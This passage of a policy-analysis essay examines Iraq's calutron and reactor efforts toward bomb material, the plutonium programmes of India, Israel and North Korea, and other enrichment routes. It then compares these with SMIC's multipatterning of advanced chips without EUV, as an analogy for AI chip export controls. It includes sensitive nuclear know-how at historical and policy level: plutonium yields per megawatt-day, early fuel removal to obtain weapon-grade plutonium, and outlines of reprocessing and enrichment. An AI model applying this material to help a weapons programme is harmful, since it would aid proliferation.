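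The low enrichment would also have hampered the second stage. A machine that lets through one uranium-238 ion in 60 can turn 18% material into 93%, but from 4% material it would reach only about 71%. It would have to process four and a half times as much uranium to collect the same amount of uranium-235.

Accounts of Al Tarmiya's total output differ. Davis and Kay give some 600 g at an average enrichment of 4%, Albright gives 685 g at 4%, and the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives 685 g at 3%. All three totals derive from Iraqi declarations. In 1996 Iraq supplied lower figures, in which output peaked at about 120 g in October 1990. The differences matter little, because on any of the three published totals the plant had collected only 20 to 27 g of uranium-235, and Al Tuwaitha about 46 g. A first goal quantity of 15 kg would have contained about 14,000 g of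 uranium-235.

### How close Iraq was to enough material

Davis and Kay wrote that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. By that estimate, counting from the bombing in January 1991, Iraq would have had enough between mid-1992 and mid-1993.

Albright's earliest possible dates are similar. He took Iraq's installation schedule, added the 6 to 12 months of delay that had already built up, and assumed that every separator would work as designed. On that basis, Iraq would have installed all 90 separators between mid-1993 and January 1994, and would have had its first 15 kg at about the same time. If it had started with low-enriched uranium, it could have had the 15 kg in the first half of 1992. Because the machines were working so badly, Albright thought the real dates would probably have been at least a year or two later.

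The estimates therefore differ mainly on whether the separators would have reached their design performance on time. At the design current and availability, the finished plant would have needed about 14 months to make 15 kg, or about eight months at the near-100% availability that some inspectors assumed. Davis and Kay themselves describe a separator that was approaching 100 mA with an availability of 15 to 25%. If the whole plant had run at 100 mA and 20% availability, it would have made about 3 kg a year and needed almost five years to make 15 kg.

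Inspectors also misunderstood at first what Iraq meant by "availability", which counted all the collecting time within a run, however weak the beam. When the Iraqis said that the R100s at Al Tuwaitha had achieved 35%, inspectors took this to mean that the machines ran at full output for 35% of the year. At that rate, the three R100s would have made about 900 g in 1990. They made about 360 g, equivalent to full output for 15% of the time.

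Even the 15% figure in Iraq's declaration was an optimistic guide to output at Al Tarmiya. Operators told the IAEA team that only about 30% of separator pump-down cycles yielded any product. The most serious faults were in the ion sources and in poorly made parts for the vacuum chambers and their liners. Installing more separators would not have fixed these faults.

Davis and Kay were confident because they had interviewed the Iraqi engineers at length and thought the engineers had "asked and solved the relevant questions" with their prototypes. The equipment also impressed them. But the progress reports from 1990 describe people still trying to get basic components to work, though with some success. In November, for example, the operators at Al Tuwaitha measured the beam of one R100, moved its collectors to a better position and greatly improved its separation. Davis and Kay also acknowledged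 that they did not know whether Iraq could have brought all 70 separators up to design.

In his own projection of Iraq's output without the war, Albright assumed that Iraq would reach 55% availability but only two-thirds of the design current. Al Tarmiya would then have made about 10 kg a year from 1995, after smaller amounts in the previous three years. On these figures, the separators alone would have produced their first 15 kg during 1995.

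The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar date by studying how the programme was run. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), she argues that Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Her estimate is for a finished weapon and covers the whole programme, including centrifuges, so we can't infer from it when the calutrons alone would have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

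She describes scientists who spent days in meetings blaming one another for delays, and who told Saddam Hussein only what suited them. In 1985 they had promised him a major breakthrough by 1990. According to an extract from her book *Unclear Physics* on the blog The Page 99 Test, Jaffar told Iraq's atomic energy commission in April 1987 that they would miss the deadline, because the electromagnetic separators were still not giving reliable results in pilot trials. The commissioners did not tell Saddam.

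Iraq signed the contract for the buildings at Al Tarmiya in the same month, before it had a machine that worked reliably. Iraqis later told inspectors that they had used the first eight separators there for research and development instead of production. Such bad management could delay a bomb by years without preventing one. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes that Iraq stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability despite "gross inefficiencies".

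The mid-1990s seem a better estimate than 1992 or 1993, given how poorly the separators were performing at the end of 1990. Albright thought that Iraq could have overcome its problems with enough time and money, because the technology is relatively straightforward. But the trade embargo of August 1990 cut off the imports the programme needed, and the war then stopped it before his view could be tested. Iraq's experience is strong evidence that a country can enrich uranium with calutrons and hide an industrial plant for doing so. Al Tarmiya never came close to industrial production, however, so there is much weaker evidence that it would have produced enough material for a bomb.

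### Feeding calutrons with partly enriched uranium

Iraq always meant to use calutrons together with another enrichment method. Its 1981 plan was to make low-enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion and finish enriching it in calutrons. The United States had combined methods in the same way during the Second World War.

A calutron's current limits how many ions it can sort, so richer feed yields more uranium-235 from the same beams. By Iraq's higher estimates, feed enriched to 2.5% uranium-235 would have more than tripled Al Tarmiya's output. Albright estimated that with low-enriched feed, Iraq could have made enough material for about one weapon a year with only about a third of the separators planned for the plant.

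Iraq's planners cared most about the time this would save. Under the plans for Al Tarmiya set out in the September 1987 study, producing the first 15 kg from natural uranium would take until about January 1993. Starting with 1.7 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.5% would bring that forward to August 1991, close to the date by which Iraq hoped to finish its first weapon.

The study gave no source for the stock, but Iraq already owned 1.77 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.6%, bought from Italy and under IAEA inspection. The study's author told inspectors that he had simply used the quantity and enrichment he was given and did not know about the Italian uranium. The numbers match the Italian uranium so closely that Albright thought the study strongly implied a plan to divert it, though Iraq never did.

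Iraq made little progress with its other sources of feed. It cut back the diffusion work in 1987 and turned to chemical enrichment, which the IAEA learned was meant to supply the calutrons with low-enriched uranium. By 1990 Iraq hoped to make about 5 tonnes a year at 4 to 8%, but it had not started building even a pilot plant. Its attempts to buy uranium that was not under inspection had failed too. If Iraq combined two methods, the first had only to make reactor-grade material, and the calutrons could then produce much more with the same magnets. But Iraq still had to get a second method working, find a willing seller, or break its agreement with the IAEA.

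### The crash programme of August 1990

Iraq chose to break the agreement after it invaded Kuwait, but with a different stock of uranium. In mid-August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the minister in charge of the weapons programme, ordered his staff to build a bomb within six months from HEU that Iraq already had. France and the Soviet Union had supplied this HEU as fuel for two research reactors at Al Tuwaitha, and the IAEA was inspecting it.

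According to Albright, the fuel had originally contained 39.5 kg of HEU, enriched to about 84% on average. That was more than 5,000 times as much HEU as the calutrons had made. In chip-control terms, Iraq had switched from working around the chokepoint to using stock whose suppliers had expected inspections to keep it out of weapons.

Iraq planned to dissolve the fuel, extract the uranium and turn it into metal. It would begin with the fresh and lightly used fuel, which held about 26 kg of highly enriched uranium and was easier to handle than the rest, which was highly radioactive. At the planned rate of one fuel element a day, processing the whole stock would have taken almost six months.

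Some of the Soviet fuel was not enriched enough for Iraq's preferred weapon design, so Iraq planned to use about 50 centrifuges to enrich it to 93%. Iraq could not make the centrifuges in time, and according to Hamza, the weapon designers began to calculate whether a bomb could use uranium enriched to less than 90%. *Nuclear*, a volume of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, lists further obstacles to recovering the uranium and designing the weapon.

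The extraction equipment was ready just before the bombing campaign began on 17 January 1991. Workers had cut the ends off one fresh fuel element but had not extracted any HEU when bombs destroyed the building. The IAEA's inspectors concluded that Iraq could not have met the six-month deadline. Several of them thought it might have finished a device by mid-1991 or the end of the year, if it had solved the remaining problems with the explosives, the neutron source and the metal parts. It would probably have had enough HEU for only one bomb, because Iraq planned to make the metal in small batches that wasted a lot of material.

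The calutrons had almost no part in this plan. Iraq considered using them to further enrich some reactor fuel that was already 10% enriched, but never worked out the details. Jaffar said that Al Tarmiya was not ready to use the inspected low-enriched uranium in August 1990 and might not have been ready until January 1992 or even January 1993. The crash programme also slowed the plant down, because from September 1990 Iraq moved many of its engineers and technicians to Al Tuwaitha to work on the reactor fuel.

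During the bombing the Iraqis moved the used fuel out of Al Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. They showed the pits to the first inspection team in May 1991, and the IAEA accounted for the material. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the agency removed the last of it from Iraq in February 1994.

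## Plutonium and the other routes to bomb material

Iraq committed to calutrons after Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq had hoped would produce plutonium. Plutonium is often the easier way to a first bomb. Gsponer and Hurni call it the cheapest and fastest option for a small country that faces no technical or political obstacle. India, Israel and North Korea all took this route, using reactors about as powerful as the one Iraq later tried to design, or less powerful. Iraq separated only a few grams of plutonium.

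### How a reactor makes plutonium

Each uranium-235 nucleus that splits in a reactor releases two or three neutrons, but the chain reaction needs only one to continue. The others escape or enter other nuclei, often those of uranium-238. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays within hours into neptunium-239 and then, over several days, into plutonium-239. The reactor therefore makes bomb material out of the isotope that an enrichment plant is designed to remove.

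Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, so a reactor that runs on it can't waste many neutrons. New neutrons move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so the reactor slows them by letting them bounce off light atoms in a material called a moderator. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many of them for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each contain an extra neutron, absorbs far fewer, and so does very pure graphite.

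Both moderators are hard to obtain. Only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is heavy, so a country needs an industrial plant to collect heavy water by the tonne. Graphite is common, but traces of boron too small to matter in other uses can spoil it for a reactor.

A reactor's heat output largely determines how much plutonium it can make. In a reactor like Israel's, each megawatt of heat sustained for a day yields about one gram, according to Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*. For a 39 MW reactor that runs for 270 days a year, this gives:

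- 39 MW × 270 days = 10,530 megawatt-days
- 10,530 × 0.98 g = 10.3 kg of plutonium a year

That is more than the 8 kg from which the IAEA assumes a state might make a bomb.

The used fuel contains little plutonium. At Dimona each kilogram of uranium held about 0.39 g, so 8 kg of plutonium would require about 20 tonnes of fuel. Leaving the fuel in longer would raise the concentration, but some of the plutonium-239 would absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons that can start a bomb's chain reaction too soon. Operators who want weapon-grade plutonium therefore take the fuel out early, after about three months at Dimona.

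They then have to reprocess the fuel by dissolving it in acid and extracting the plutonium with a solvent. The chemistry has been public for decades, but the fuel is so radioactive that they must work by remote control behind thick shielding. The plutonium route therefore needs a suitable reactor, a moderator and a reprocessing plant.

### India, Israel and North Korea

India obtained its CIRUS reactor from countries that later tried to stop others from doing the same. The 40 MW reactor, near Mumbai, started up in July 1960. Canada supplied the design and helped pay for the reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water, according to IPFM's *India shuts down CIRUS reactor* (2010). CIRUS produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Helpers* traces all of India's plutonium-producing reactors and heavy-water plants to foreign designs. It also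 describes a German broker who smuggled at least 130 tons of heavy water to India, which shows that heavy water remained scarce even for a country with experience.

Israel built its Dimona reactor, which probably began operating around 1964, with French help. The director told American visitors in 1961 that Israel had chosen natural uranium because it wanted to produce as much as possible at home. The official power was 26 MW, but the reactor had three cooling loops of 13 MW each, so Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume that it ran at about 40 MW from the start.

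Israel probably raised the reactor's power to about 70 MW in the early 1970s. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who worked at Dimona until 1985, later described how fast liquid flowed through the reprocessing plant and how much plutonium the liquid contained. From his figures, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculate that the plant produced about 20 kg of plutonium a year. They estimate that Israel had made about 830 kg by the end of 2020.

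North Korea had much less outside help. Nautilus Institute (2015) describes North Korea's Yongbyon reactor as indigenous and dates its start to 1986. It produces 25 MW of heat, burns natural uranium and uses graphite as its moderator, so North Korea did not need heavy water. The Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea* reports that the North Koreans modelled the reactor on Calder Hall, a British reactor of the 1950s. The design, like that of Iraq's separators, was old and outsiders had documented it well.

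Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist, visited North Korea three times between 2004 and 2006. The director of the Yongbyon centre told him the country made its own corrosion-resistant steel and all the chemicals for reprocessing, including the solvent. Hecker (2006), in *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program*, estimated that North Korea had separated 40 to 50 kg of plutonium, enough for six to eight bombs, before its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The 20 years between the reactor's start and the test overstate the technical difficulty, because an agreement with the United States kept the reactor shut from 1994 until after November 2002.

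North Korea found it harder to expand. A second reactor would have raised plutonium production tenfold, but construction had barely resumed in 2006. The director blamed delays at the factories meant to supply it, saying that "it is difficult to import, so we must do everything ourselves". But the small reactor has continued to make plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) reports signs that it was still operating and cites an IAEA assessment that North Korea had reprocessed fuel that year.

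### Why Osirak was a poor source of plutonium

Iraq tried to buy a natural-uranium reactor from Canada and France in the 1970s. Albright writes that both attempts failed, partly because suppliers had tightened their export controls after India's nuclear test. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the French reactor Iraq wanted used graphite and could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor cooled by ordinary water.

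Osirak needed enriched fuel, so it did not free Iraq from the enrichment chokepoint. The fuel was 93% uranium-235 and contained too little uranium-238 to make much plutonium. Iraq would have had to add natural or depleted uranium to absorb spare neutrons. Hans Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's inspections, said in 1981 that the most productive arrangement would be to place 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel and surround the core with a blanket of more uranium.

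Estimates of Osirak's possible output vary widely, partly because they assume different arrangements. The table lists the estimates reported by Albright, by Reiter, and by Gruemm in *Safeguards and Tamuz*.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg, or up to 10 kg with a blanket |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | At most 2 kg |
| French, unofficial | About 4 kg |
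| Israeli | About 8 kg |
| Gruemm, 1981 | 8 to 16 kg in the best arrangement |
| Jeremy Tamsett, defending the bombing | 25 kg |

Tamsett's figure is about what a 70 MW natural-uranium reactor would make if it ran every day of the year. Osirak had a nominal power of 70 MW but, as Reiter notes, could have run at only 40 MW, and it had fewer spare neutrons for making plutonium than a natural-uranium reactor. At the other extreme, the US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

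Gruemm's higher figures would also have required several complete loads of fuel a year. Iraq had received only about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly one load, and France could refuse to send more. France was already trying to switch Iraq to Caramel, a fuel enriched to only 7%, which Iraq could not have used directly in a bomb.

Iraq would also have had to hide plutonium production from the French technicians, who were to stay at the reactor until 1989, and from the IAEA, which planned inspections every two weeks once more fuel arrived. According to Reiter, making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times.

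Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, argued that Iraq could keep inspectors away, as it did for several months after an Iranian air raid in September 1980. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman pointed out that any country could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. These are good objections to relying on inspections alone, and Gruemm himself accepted that detecting a violation was not enough without consequences. But if Iraq had expelled the inspectors, it would probably have lost its French fuel, and the reactor would soon have stopped.

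Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating.

### Iraq's own reactor and its few grams of plutonium

When talks with France on rebuilding Osirak broke down, Iraq began designing its own reactor under the name Project 182. The 40 MW reactor was to burn natural uranium and use heavy water. Iraq modeled it on Canada's NRX, as India had done with CIRUS. Albright estimates that such a reactor could make 8 to 10 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year.

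The reactor would have needed 30 to 40 tonnes of heavy water, and Iraq had no plant to make it. According to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996), Iraqi work on heavy water had not gone beyond reading the technical literature and making preliminary laboratory measurements. Iraq let the reactor project lapse in mid-1988, while it was still at the study stage, because the calutrons had priority for people and money.

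Hiding a reactor was also difficult. After the bombing, Iraq asked several foreign companies about building one underground. A Soviet study projected huge costs, and another company warned that intelligence agencies would probably detect the reactor.

Iraq learned to separate plutonium on a small scale. In 1988 its laboratory at Al Tuwaitha, which an Italian company had equipped, extracted 2.26 g from a used fuel element that the IAEA had exempted from inspection. The laboratory later extracted another 2.7 g from uranium that Iraq had secretly irradiated in its Soviet-built research reactor, in breach of its agreement with the IAEA. The total of about 5 g was less than a thousandth of the amount needed for one bomb. Iraq gained practice in reprocessing from these experiments, but it had little material to reprocess because it lacked a larger reactor.

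### Whether the bombing delayed Iraq

Many American officials have credited the Israeli raid with preventing Iraq from having a nuclear weapon by the time of the 1991 war. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. Tamsett argued that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time. He also thought enrichment used resources Iraq might otherwise have spent on secret reactors.

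Reiter argues that the raid did not cause a substantial delay, because Osirak was unlikely to produce a bomb's worth of plutonium without France noticing and cutting off the fuel. Even with enough plutonium, Iraq would probably not have had a working bomb by 1991, since its engineers had not finished designing one. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, also finds no evidence of a delay and thinks the attack may have sped up the programme.

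Saddam Hussein became more committed to building nuclear weapons after the raid. He released Jaffar from prison in September 1981 and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. By Reiter's figures, Iraq's nuclear effort eventually grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jaffar told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* adds that the raid rid Saddam of the French contractors and monitors who would have watched the reactor.

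Iraq's interest in enrichment, however, predated the raid and went back to the 1970s. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed before, but also left Iraq with a harder and slower technical route.

Whether this counts as a delay depends on what Iraq would have done without the raid. Khidhir Hamza, the former Iraqi official, said Project 182 began in the late 1970s, whereas Iraq told the IAEA it began in 1984 or 1985. If Hamza was right, Iraq already wanted an uninspected reactor before the raid, and the raid may have diverted effort from it. But Albright later concluded that Hamza had exaggerated his experiences. Project 182's designers also planned to reuse pumps and heat exchangers from the wreck of Osirak, which suggests they were responding to the bombing.

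Braut-Hegghammer's account fits this evidence best. Iraq lost a reactor it could run only with French fuel and moved to a method that outsiders were not watching. A natural-uranium reactor might well have been quicker than calutrons, but Iraq had failed to buy one before the raid and made little progress building one afterwards.

### Other ways to enrich uranium

Iraq worked on at least five enrichment methods. The table compares the main alternatives to calutrons.

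| Method | Hardest requirements | Who made bomb material with it | How far Iraq got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Porous barriers that resist a corrosive gas, and compressors for hundreds of stages | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China | Slight separation in the laboratory |
| Gas centrifuges | Strong, precisely balanced rotors | Pakistan, among others | A working test machine in 1990 |
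| Aerodynamic process | Finely made separating tubes, compressors and a great deal of electricity | South Africa | No known work |
| Chemical exchange | Special solvents or resins, and long running times | No known country | Laboratory work and pilot-plant designs |
| Lasers | Precisely tuned, powerful lasers | No known country | One basic experiment |

For gaseous diffusion, Iraq made only one type of working barrier, from anodised aluminium, which was probably too fragile for an industrial plant. It also tried and failed to copy foreign compressors. Iraq stopped the work in 1989.

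Centrifuges use much less energy than diffusion and fit in a smaller building that is easier to hide. Pakistan built its plant from designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, brought home in the 1970s from a Dutch company working for the European enrichment firm Urenco. Pakistan therefore succeeded by copying a denied technology and importing parts for it, rather than by finding a way to do without centrifuges.

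Iraq took a similar path when it began work on this type of centrifuge in 1988. A German expert, Bruno Stemmler, gave it secret drawings, and another, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 40 finished rotors. By mid-1990, a test machine was spinning at up to 60,000 revolutions per minute. Albright projected that without the war, Iraq's centrifuges would have made 45 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year by 1997, compared with 10 kg from its calutrons. The 1990 trade embargo blocked some of the machine tools Iraq still needed. Unlike its calutrons, Iraq's centrifuges depended on a few foreign specialists and their stolen documents.

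South Africa enriched its bomb uranium with an aerodynamic process at Valindaba, near Pretoria. The plant blew a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen into small tubes at high speed, which made the gas whirl and the heavier molecules move outwards. Gsponer and Hurni mistakenly list South Africa with Pakistan as a country that used centrifuges, possibly because engineers sometimes call the aerodynamic device a stationary-wall centrifuge. The process used even more electricity than diffusion, but it produced enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs, which South Africa later dismantled. South Africa is therefore a better example than Iraq of a country that succeeded with a wasteful enrichment method.

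Chemical exchange relies on a very slight difference in how readily the two isotopes move between two liquids, or between a liquid and a resin. France and Japan each developed a version. In 1980 France invited Iraq to help develop the French one. According to Hamza, France wanted Iraq to accept Caramel fuel for Osirak in return. Iraq refused and later tried to copy both versions to make feed for its calutrons.

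Laser enrichment uses light tuned so that only one isotope absorbs it. The United States developed the method for commercial production, but in 1995 Gsponer and Hurni considered it too sophisticated for developing countries to use soon. Iraq's laser team never separated any uranium, and told inspectors that export controls and suppliers' refusals had kept it from buying advanced laser equipment.

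### A different process and an inferior one

A country can make bomb material without centrifuges by using calutrons or reactors. Calutrons make the same enriched uranium as centrifuges but need much more labour and electricity. Reactors make plutonium, a different material that can replace enriched uranium in a bomb.

Each kilogram made by an inferior process costs more than it would from the better machine, so the total extra cost grows with the amount a country wants. Iraq could accept this for 15 kg, but calutrons would have been a poor way to supply a large arsenal. A different process, such as making plutonium, has its own costs, which may be lower. Dimona's original design could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year from a single reactor, while Al Tarmiya needed 90 separators for a similar theoretical rate.

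Suppliers also have to control the two kinds of route differently. Restrictions on centrifuge parts do not stop a country from building a reactor, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group needed separate rules for reactors and reprocessing equipment. Those rules helped to block Iraq because the plutonium route, unlike the calutrons, required its own scarce inputs.

Anyone assessing a different process also needs to check that its product is equivalent. Plutonium does not work in the simplest bomb design, used at Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another. It needs an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the material from all sides at once. North Korea's first test yielded less than a kiloton, compared with about 10 to 60 kilotons for the first tests of other declared nuclear powers, though Chinese specialists thought North Korea had aimed for only four kilotons.

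The same distinction applies to AI chips. Multipatterning is closer to the calutrons, because it prints similar chips with more steps and more waste. A more efficient algorithm is closer to plutonium if it lets developers build an equally capable AI model without better chips.

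## Printing advanced chips without EUV

Multipatterning lets a chipmaker print lines several times finer than its lithography machine can resolve. Intel and TSMC both made 7 nm-class chips this way before they turned to EUV. China's SMIC uses the method because it cannot buy EUV machines, and by 2026 its transistor density was about the same as that of TSMC's 6 nm process. SMIC needs more steps than TSMC to reach that density, and it still depends on machines from ASML.

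### What one exposure can print

Engineers describe the fineness of a pattern by its pitch, the distance from one edge of a line to the same edge of the next. Half the pitch is roughly the width of a single line. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

Immersion DUV uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. A lens working in air cannot exceed an NA of 1, but the water in an immersion machine allows 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else that affects the print, such as the angle of the light and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer.

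Engineers can lower k1 by improving those things, but k1 cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the lines on the mask split it into separate beams. The finer the lines, the further apart the beams spread. The lens must collect at least two beams to form an image, and at a k1 of 0.25 two beams just fit at its opposite edges. If the lines are any finer, one beam misses the lens and the wafer receives uniform light instead of a pattern.

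For an immersion machine, 193 / 1.35 is about 143 nm, so the smallest half-pitch possible with a single exposure is about 36 nm and the smallest pitch about 71.5 nm. Factories stay a little above this limit. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm in some upper wiring layers of SMIC's newest process. These pitches correspond to a k1 of about 0.28, which is close to the limit.

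A standard EUV machine has an NA of only 0.33, but its 13.5 nm wavelength more than compensates, allowing a minimum pitch of about 20 nm.

### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest form of double patterning prints every other line, etches those lines into the wafer, and then prints the remaining lines in between. Each exposure only has to resolve lines spaced at twice the final pitch. But the machine must place the second set exactly halfway between the first, and any error leaves one gap too wide and the next too narrow.

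For the finest layers, chipmakers therefore prefer a self-aligned method, which works as follows:

1. The lithography machine prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at twice the pitch the chip needs.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film of even thickness, which covers their tops, their sides and the floor between them.
3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it on the sides.
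4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Two thin walls, called spacers, remain where each mandrel stood, so there are now twice as many lines.
5. The factory uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

Quadruple patterning uses the lines from the first round as mandrels for a second. If the machine prints lines at a pitch of 130 nm, the first round reduces the pitch to 65 nm and the second to 32.5 nm.

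Self-aligned quadruple patterning uses only one exposure to define the lines. Film thickness sets their spacing, and factories can control thickness more precisely than the position of a second exposure. The method can make only regular rows of lines, so the factory needs further, accurately positioned exposures to cut them wherever the circuit requires a gap.

### The calculation for SMIC's N+3 process

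SMIC calls its successive 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Chips made on N+1 appeared in 2022, and in 2023 Huawei returned to making its own flagship phone processors, using N+2. SMIC uses N+3 to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones.

The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm and a half-pitch of 16.25 nm. An immersion machine would need these values of k1 to print them:

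- Single exposure: 16.25 / 143 = 0.11
- Double patterning, with mandrels at twice the pitch: 32.5 / 143 = 0.23
- Quadruple patterning, with mandrels at four times the pitch: 65 / 143 = 0.45

Double patterning would require a k1 just below the 0.25 limit, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning. This raises k1 to 0.45, which makes the exposure easy but shifts the difficulty to the extra films, etches and cuts. By the same calculation, some other wiring layers are close to needing a second round of spacers.

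| Wiring layer | Pitch | k1 with double patterning | k1 with quadruple patterning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest wires, TSMC N6 | About 40 nm | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Third layer, SMIC N+3 | 40 nm | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Second layer, SMIC N+3 | 38 nm | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Finest wires, SMIC N+3 | 32.5 nm | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Finest wires, TSMC 5 nm | 28 nm | 0.20 | 0.39 |

TSMC's N6, a process of similar density that uses EUV for some layers, can make its finest wires with double patterning. The contrast with N+3 applies only to the wiring. Ahmad and Wagner measured pitches of about 32 nm in N+3 and 34 nm in N6 for the fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current in a modern transistor. Fins at either pitch would need quadruple patterning on an immersion machine.

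Optical limits would not stop SMIC from printing even finer features. In *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, published in early 2023, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that quadruple patterning on immersion machines could print the 28 nm wires of TSMC's 5 nm process. It calculated that the same technique could print the 40 nm wires of a 7 nm process on older DUV machines that use no water. The firm expected both to cost more than the usual methods but thought a government could afford the difference.

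Alignment is a tighter constraint than resolution. The finest wires in N+3 are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, which leaves about 10 nm between neighbours. Cuts and vertical connections must land on the intended wire without touching the next one. One of ASML's best immersion machines of 2022 could align a layer to within 1.5 nm, but each additional mask adds another alignment error.

### What the teardowns found

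Huawei and SMIC publish little about their processes, so outsiders learn about them by buying phones and taking the chips apart. Observers disagreed about whether Huawei's Kirin 9030 used a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2 before TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, identified the process as N+3 in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). TechInsights concluded from its measurements that N+3 was a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology and significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

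In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, which had just opened a competing laboratory, published its own teardown. Ahmad, Wagner and their colleagues photographed the bare die, then cut slices thin enough to examine with an electron microscope. They cut in two perpendicular directions because each exposes only half the wiring layers. For comparison, they did the same to the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6.

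The team inferred the patterning steps from regularities in the chip. Its finest wires alternate between slightly wider and slightly narrower, a trace of repeated spacer steps. The fins were harder to interpret because their spacing in the processor cores fitted either one starting grid or an unusual combination of two. The spacing in a slice through some memory cells, which the team had first mistaken for part of the graphics processor, better fitted a single grid of 128 nm divided by four.

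By their measurements, SMIC's N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6. These figures are weighted averages for two common circuit blocks, not counts of every transistor on the chip. N+3 is 5% denser because its standard cells, the small blocks designers build circuits from, are 228 nm high, while N6's are 240 nm. The transistor gates have the same 57 nm pitch in both processes.

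SMIC made its cells shorter partly by placing the electrical contact for each gate directly above the transistor, which TSMC does not do in N6. SMIC also runs five of its finest wires through each cell, where TSMC runs four through a slightly taller one, so SMIC needs the 32.5 nm pitch.

The SemiAnalysis article's title refers to those wires, which are closer together than the finest wires in Intel's current Panther Lake processors, whose pitch is 36 nm. Intel makes these processors on 18A, one of the most advanced processes in the world. It can space the signal wires more loosely because 18A delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for them on the front. N+3 is still 38% less dense than 18A's most compact cells. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, it is also about half as dense as TSMC's N3P, which has 224 million transistors per square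 millimetre.

The Kirin 9030 lags behind competing phone chips despite its similar density to N6. According to Ahmad and Wagner, its Pro version performs on a par with Android flagships from three years earlier. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer calculation on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Apple has both a better process and a better core design, so this comparison is a poor measure of SMIC's process alone. A fairer test of SMIC's progress is a mid-sized Huawei core whose design barely changed between the last two chips. It takes up about 22% less area on N+3 than on N+2, mostly because of the new process.

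### Yield and cost

Phone teardowns cannot measure yield, because dies that failed never reach a phone, but they can help narrow down the cost. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructed the complete set of masks for N+3, which analysts can use to estimate how many steps each wafer goes through. The number of steps does not show how many dies work or how much of the loss SMIC and the Chinese government absorb.

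Tom's Hardware quoted TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy as expecting N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its very fine wires. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. They describe that process as still in development, so the figures may not apply to N+3.

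Low yield can raise the cost of a working die much more than the extra steps do. A factory with a 20% yield needs three times as many wafers as one with a 60% yield to produce the same number of working dies. If each wafer also costs 45% more, a working die costs more than four times as much.

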